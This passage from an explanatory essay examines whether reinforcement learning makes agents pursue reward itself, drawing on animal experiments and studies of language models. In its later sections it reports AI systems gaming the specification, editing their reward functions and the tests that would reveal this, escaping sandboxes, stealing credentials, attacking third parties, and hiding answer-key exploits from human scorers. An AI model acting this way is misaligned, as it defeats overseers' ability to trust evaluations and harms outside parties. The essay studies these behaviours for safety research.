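Experiments with much stronger stimulation began in the 1950s. *James Olds* (National Academy of Sciences, 1999) describes how Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a brief current through an electrode in its brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed later work in which rats could step on a pedal to give themselves a pulse of up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. With an electrode in the most effective place, they stepped on it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat stepped on it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

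To test whether this was only a compulsion that developed in a small box, Olds had rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. A recent pulse could not have been driving these runs, so the rats must have remembered something from earlier days. Well-fed rats also endured painful shocks from the floor to reach the pedal, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

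These rats had to experience the stimulation before they sought it, like the REALab agents that learned to carry off the blocks, so they don't show that an animal would plan in advance to take control of its reward. An electrode also excites every kind of cell near its tip. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* (2020) concludes that this sort of reward need not pass through dopamine neurons, so the rats may have been pursuing something other than their brain's learning signal. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) avoided that problem by using light to stimulate only dopamine neurons, and the mice pressed eagerly with no sign of having had enough. But the mice received 50 pulses per second, the unnaturally fast rate that Millard's rats also worked for.

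### When food loses its value

Another kind of experiment tests whether an animal acts with a result in mind. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers pair the pellets with a drug that makes the rat sick, then return it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a moderately trained rat now presses less than one that had the pellets and the sickness on separate days. No press has ever had a bad result, so an algorithm like REINFORCE would have nothing to learn from. The rat has to combine its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) found the same effect in briefly trained mice that had just drunk a lot of the flavour they had been working for.

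After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat. Bouton notes that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create such a habit. But when a tone signalled that pressing might produce a pellet, and only half the tones led to one, rats still pressed because they wanted the pellet, even after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. When every tone led to a pellet, they formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable.

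Researchers have found it harder to create habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, after either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. The students with more practice did not develop a stronger habit of pressing the pedal that no longer mattered. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can also mistake deliberate actions for habits. If they don't reduce a result's value enough, people may go on working because they still want it.

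These experiments show that rats and people can choose actions by their expected results, but leave open whether the rat wants the pellet or the internal reward it causes, because sickness devalues both. As with the magic box, both hypotheses fit the behaviour. To separate them, researchers would have to offer the rat food that causes no internal reward, which would be hard to do without changing the rat's behaviour in other ways.

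Turner later narrowed the scope of his essay, and the results also place human behaviour outside that narrower scope, because people often plan. If he is right about people, his conclusion extends to at least some planners, and something other than the lack of a world model keeps them from pursuing reward.

### Selection for reproductive fitness

Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the argument from selection, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Cohen replies on the podcast Hear This Idea that people are fairly good at spreading their genes, though not amazing, because evolution is slow. Given many more generations, he would expect more people to aim explicitly at spreading their genes, unless some irreversible event came first. He expects future training algorithms to discard lower-reward policies much faster than evolution discards unfit ones.

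Natural selection also acts only on events that really happen, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. As a simplified calculation, suppose an inherited eagerness to donate starts in one man in a million, and the odds that a man has it rise by 1 percent each generation. Half of men would have it after about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years. If the odds doubled each generation, it would take about 20 generations, or 500 years. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate situations involving sperm banks and contraception, and adjust the policy before any of them occurred, much as Dreamer trains on imagined sequences.

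Cohen is right that this makes training a more powerful optimizer than evolution. But as with planners, imagining more cases may or may not encourage tampering, depending on whether the training algorithm scores predicted reward or the imagined state of the world.

Turner's argument about genes also weakens his comparison with evolution. If genes can't easily attach a motive to a learned concept, evolution could hardly have made people want inclusive genetic fitness, a concept biologists introduced only in the 1960s. Gradient descent doesn't have this obstacle because it directly adjusts the policy's weights, including any that represent reward.

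Evolution also has no counterpart to the paper in front of the camera. A sperm donor with a hundred children has actually increased his fitness, and there is no separate record of fitness for him to falsify. The comparison is therefore relevant to whether selection makes agents pursue what it selects for, but not to whether an agent would prefer a reward signal to the thing the signal is meant to measure.

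### How far the human case carries over

For many adults, the answer to the first three of the four questions is yes. They plan decades ahead, feel pleasure and pain while they act, and understand that a drug could produce pleasure directly. The answer to the fourth varies, since some people give up almost everything for a drug, while many say they would refuse the experience machine. If pleasure counts as reward, people are a counterexample to the claim that any capable planner that learns from reward and understands its source will try to take control of that source.

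Humans are a poor guide to how often artificial agents will seek reward, because nobody has established why people hold back from doing so. If the reason is innate drives, an agent whose goals come only from reinforcement learning would lack that protection. Values learned through reinforcement could also protect an artificial agent, but only if its training instilled them before it learned to seek reward. If Herd is right, this protection would weaken as agents became better at predicting reward. Language models complicate the comparison because, like humans, they are not pure reinforcement learners. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on a great deal of text about people who pursue pleasure and people who turn it down.

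## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict a very large amount of text. By the end of this pretraining, the model can explain what a reward function is and how students cheat in exams. A language model therefore learns about reward before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the trash robot in Turner's story learned what its button did after training had already strengthened its interest in trash.

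Reinforcement learning then takes one of two main forms. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* divides the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps: developers teach the model to follow instructions, train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use that network's scores as the reward. In the second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that because the program checks only the end of an attempt, training reinforces successful cheating as strongly as doing the work.

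### Thoughts about reward before reinforcement begins

In 2022 Turner argued that reward seeking would have to start early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not know about reward that early. He withdrew this argument in a follow-up essay, because language models learn the concept of reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes thinks about what will score well, and the resulting answers receive more reward, training can strengthen that kind of thinking like any other.

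How often the model has such thoughts at the start makes a large difference. Suppose a share $p$ of its answers involve reasoning about the grader, meaning whatever process scores the answers, and that these earn $\Delta$ more reward on average. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of reasoning this way, the expected REINFORCE update to it is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The update is about 10,000 times larger at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.000001$, the rate at which the robot pressed its button. A behavior that starts at the lower rate takes about 9,000 times as long to reach half of all answers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that the state of a model before heavy reinforcement learning deserves more attention.

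The early concept of reward is one of three reasons Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that the pretraining text contains a stereotype of smart AIs that always try to get reward, and a model that classifies itself as a smart AI may act accordingly. He also thinks it is easier than he once expected for developers to give a model whatever priorities they choose. They could tell it to pursue reward, or record what it does under that instruction and then train it on the recordings with the instruction removed. But this third reason mostly concerns reward optimizers that developers build on purpose. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously.

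### Gaming the task and wanting the reward

Many people thought that cheating by recent language models refuted Turner's 2022 essay. Turner says he almost agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that the phrase "reward hacking" had misled him and his critics, because researchers have used it since 2016 for two different things. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected outputs of each unit test into its code without solving the problem. The other is optimizing reward, as when a model overwrites its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner thinks almost all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

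Specification gaming is common, though its frequency varies widely between models. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report, gives results that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't establish what a model wants, because a model can cheat out of a trained habit, and one that wants a high score can behave well when it suspects a test.

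Others think these models already pursue reward, or something very close to it. Paul Christiano, who doubted Turner's argument in the comments in 2022, gave a series of public lectures on the subject in 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is a little more cautious, describing current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a model motivated to perform well in training and evaluations.

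Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions reward. Turner doesn't think this proves that a model wants reward for its own sake. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It might also want reward as a means to something else. It contradicts his essay only if it wants reward for its own sake. He is right that the words alone can't distinguish these cases, but wanting reward as a means and wanting it for its own sake would look the same to a developer whose model had just edited its reward function.

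Turner turned his view into two questions with explicit criteria. To meet the criteria for the first, a published result must show a system trained by reinforcement learning that, when clearly given the choice, gets more reward instead of doing the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, not from instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

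The second question is whether such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning or from stories about AI. A positive answer to the first question is necessary but not sufficient to show that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour. Researchers would also need credible evidence, such as finding the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, or showing that it persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs are removed.

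### An early test of tampering

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study from 2024. The researchers trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks in which gaming the specification earned reward, beginning with flattering a user's political views and later including editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. Turner writes that it modified the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper's count is 45 of 32,768, and in 7 of those the model also altered the tests that might have revealed the change.

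Even the higher count is a rate of only 0.14 percent, so the correction doesn't support the claim that trained models generally tamper when they can. But a model that never considers editing a file hasn't chosen to forgo reward. To learn about preferences, researchers need a model that understands which behaviour will be rewarded and has a reason to do something else.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

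A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing the models' beliefs. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

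For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. One set might describe a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and another set might describe users who prefer ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same coding tasks. Let $p_1$ be the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions, having read that the grader likes them and users don't, and $p_2$ the rate for the second copy, which read the reverse. The result is the gap between the two rates in log-odds:

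$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader.

Simpler designs had failed. When documents described only one authority's preference, models assumed that the other authorities shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well either, since a capable model may recognize the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized it and chose the users' style. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

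They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

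| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding that Claude Fable 5 behaved differently and earned less reward when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader during training. At least some language models therefore use their beliefs about reward when they choose what to do. The CoinRun agent gave no sign of doing so when it ran past the wall to which its own critic assigned the highest value.

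However, the experiment does not offer Turner's choice. In the 87 percent condition, the model finished its task, so it never had to give that up for the reward. The experiment compares two authorities' wishes, and neither wish involves altering a reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Their definition is broader than Turner's, but it may be close enough for Cohen's purposes because a grader's preferences are a form of goal-information.

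The o3 findings may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. This counts against treating the o3 findings as the normal effect of RLVR, though one negative result from a different model doesn't overturn them.

Training a model to cheat seems to make its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour more. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

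### A model trained where cheating pays

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model from the large Opus class on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that did not try hard to prevent reward hacking.

The model, which the researchers call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and did worse things afterwards. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third parties to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and in another simulation it tried to hijack the grader. The checkpoint the researchers started from never carried out an unauthorized attack, so the additional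 training is a likely cause.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misbehaviour would have earned a high reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused when someone urged it to escape to the open internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it in an added prompt that it would be graded and by making a grader visible.

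Hacker-Opus is the clearest case so far of the agent Turner doubted. It partly meets his criteria, because no one had told it to maximize reward and it targeted the reward function itself. But it is debatable whether training on 80 environments picked for their flaws counts as standard. The published summary also doesn't report a test in which Hacker-Opus chose between the task and the reward across varied tasks, so there is no rate to compare with Turner's 70 percent. A follow-up that offered it that choice would help resolve this dispute more than another demonstration that it cheats.

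At the same time, the model behaves much as one would expect from Turner's theory of reward. Training strengthened its interest in scores in situations that resembled the graded tasks, but left its behavior elsewhere mostly unchanged. A single settled goal of maximizing reward would presumably have affected its behavior elsewhere too, unless the model saw no reward available there. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or interest in reward beyond the current episode.

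Learning to cheat does not always lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce earlier Anthropic work with smaller open models. The models consistently learned to hack their rewards, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

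Language models train on many kinds of task, and theorists have started to ask what this variety selects for. The mathematics begins with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $s(a)$ score how strongly an answer $a$ shows some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and let $T$ be the average score over all the model's answers. If one round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by $w(a)$, then

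$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s)$$

A trait spreads when training makes the answers that show it more likely. Suppose 1 percent of answers mention the grader, and training makes each of them 10 percent more likely. The covariance between mentioning the grader and the factor by which an answer's probability changes is then 0.001, so the share rises by 0.1 percentage points, from 1 to 1.1 percent.

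*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation in simulations and on small language models. In one simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait tended to accompany quality. The trait still spread, and its growth closely matched the equation. The equation thus gives a precise form to Turner's remark that selection for reward is also selection for whatever goes along with it. It also covers the robot that never presses its button, because a trait that appears in no sampled answer cannot grow, however much reward it would bring. But the equation holds for any change in probabilities, so it can be used to make predictions only when there is a reason to expect a particular covariance.

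Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely. Each attempt at a task involves either reasoning about reward or using a skill specific to that task. Both kinds of attempt can eventually reach full reward, and practice on one task carries over to others to some degree. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 training updates. A task-specific skill gets all 1,000 if there is only one task, but only 10 if the updates are split evenly among 100 tasks. If a tenth of the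 practice in reasoning about reward carries over to every other task, that reasoning gets the equivalent of 109 updates on each task (10 direct and 99 carried over), and if all of it carries over, it gets 1,000.

In simulations, reward seeking became more common as training became more varied, provided that reward seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as task-specific skills. Even a model that very rarely reasoned about reward at first could become a reward seeker if its training was varied enough. The post warns against taking the details seriously. For example, the simulations assume that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward.

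Turner's 2022 answer about mazes and sonnets was that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The toy model also shows that this answer leaves out how fast each strategy improves. Two strategies that can reach the same final reward may improve at different speeds, and training may settle on the faster one before the other catches up.

A model trained on varied tasks could instead learn to work out what the user wants and do it. That skill should transfer between tasks about as well as working out what the grader wants. One commenter on the post made a similar point about arithmetic, which transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it alone gives no reason to favour the grader over the user. For that, training also needs tasks where the grader is wrong, which are examples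 of Finnveden's small gaps between reward and task.

This is also why the fix for CoinRun may not work here. Moving the coin in a few levels penalized a policy that only ran to the right, but as Højmark and colleagues point out, no rearrangement of tasks penalizes a policy that correctly works out what will be rewarded in each task. Developers can reduce reward seekers' advantage by making the reward more accurate, but even if it were perfectly accurate, reward seekers would still earn as much reward as the models that developers want.

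### The penalty for departing from the pretrained model

Developers often add a penalty to the reward that discourages a model from moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they had before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. With $\pi_0$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

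$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $y$ is an answer. This has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize then equals $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

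The solution reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. Suppose tampering earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0.5, and the reference model tampers in one answer in a million.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of tampering rise | Resulting probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.025 | 490 million | 99.8% |

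Tampering goes from very rare in the first row to almost certain in the last, though the penalty is only four times weaker. Anyone relying on the penalty for safety would need to know the rewards and the reference probabilities fairly accurately.

Cohen thinks such a penalty could keep his conclusion from applying to some agents, because they might violate his second assumption, about rational learning. Putting a piece of paper in front of the camera may be a good experiment for a reward maximizer. But if people would hardly ever do it, a model pretrained on human behaviour gives it a very low probability, and the penalty discourages it. The effect is similar to that of the pessimistic agent he designed with Hutter, but without any guarantee. He doesn't expect it to last, because an agent that closely imitates people can't be much better than they are, so developers who want more than human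 performance will have to weaken the penalty. Some recipes for training reasoning models already leave it out.

The penalty is also less effective over long tasks. With $\beta = 0.1$, always taking an action to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million incurs a one-time penalty of about 1.4 units of reward. If the reference model gives fairly high probability to everything the agent does afterwards, and the tampering brings an extra 0.5 at every step, the extra reward exceeds the penalty after three steps. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues made a general version of this argument in their 2024 paper. In an unprecedented situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to many simple continuations, so a capable agent that has brought about such a situation can pursue reward there with little further penalty.

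According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the penalty also made models' written reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it no longer reflected how they reached their answers. One possible reason is that the penalty discourages the model from writing unlikely text, such as an open plan to cheat, while the reward still encourages the cheating.

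### Deployed models and models that keep learning

A deployed model with fixed weights can still encounter plenty of goal-information in its work, such as unit tests, user ratings or a monitor that checks its output, and it can learn from scores in its context. Whether the model treats a number as a reward matters more than whether the number really is one.

Hindustan Times reports that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations worked together in June 2026, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. In less than a day, they worked out how a program produced the answer keys to their tasks. They then spent days working on a way to hide this, in case a human scorer read their transcripts and disqualified them. At least some of the time, these agents clearly chose actions by their consequences several days ahead. They also treated an evaluation score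 as worth protecting.

Language models also give weight to the proximal model, as one would expect of systems trained on text about computers and their own training. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one, after metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers. They chose this transcript for its clarity, but in their tests of reward seeking, both early and late checkpoints also searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples.

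The fourth question is whether a model would take reward without doing the task. For a deployed model, this seems to depend on the situation. Hacker-Opus would probably take the reward if it could see a grader, and otherwise do as it was asked. That makes ordinary use safer than Cohen's argument suggests, but it makes evaluations much less informative, because a model is most likely to notice a grader during an evaluation. Developers also can't be sure how such a model would behave on tasks that only look graded, which include most programming.

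A model that keeps learning after deployment is closer to the agent in the 2022 argument. It still receives reward, so if it ever tampers with that reward successfully, training will make it more likely to tamper again. If it understands this process, it also has the reason Pope gives for interfering, which is that whoever controls the reward can change its goals. However, frequent corrections could catch bad habits early, if the people or programs grading the model can recognize them.

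How far such a model would go to increase its reward depends on how long its episodes are. Hacker-Opus, like BoMAI, seemed to pursue reward only within the current episode. But unlike BoMAI, it was not confined to a sealed room, and it attacked computers outside its task to improve its score within the episode. If a company gave such a model a year-long job with a single reward at the end, control over the grader would be useful to it throughout that year.
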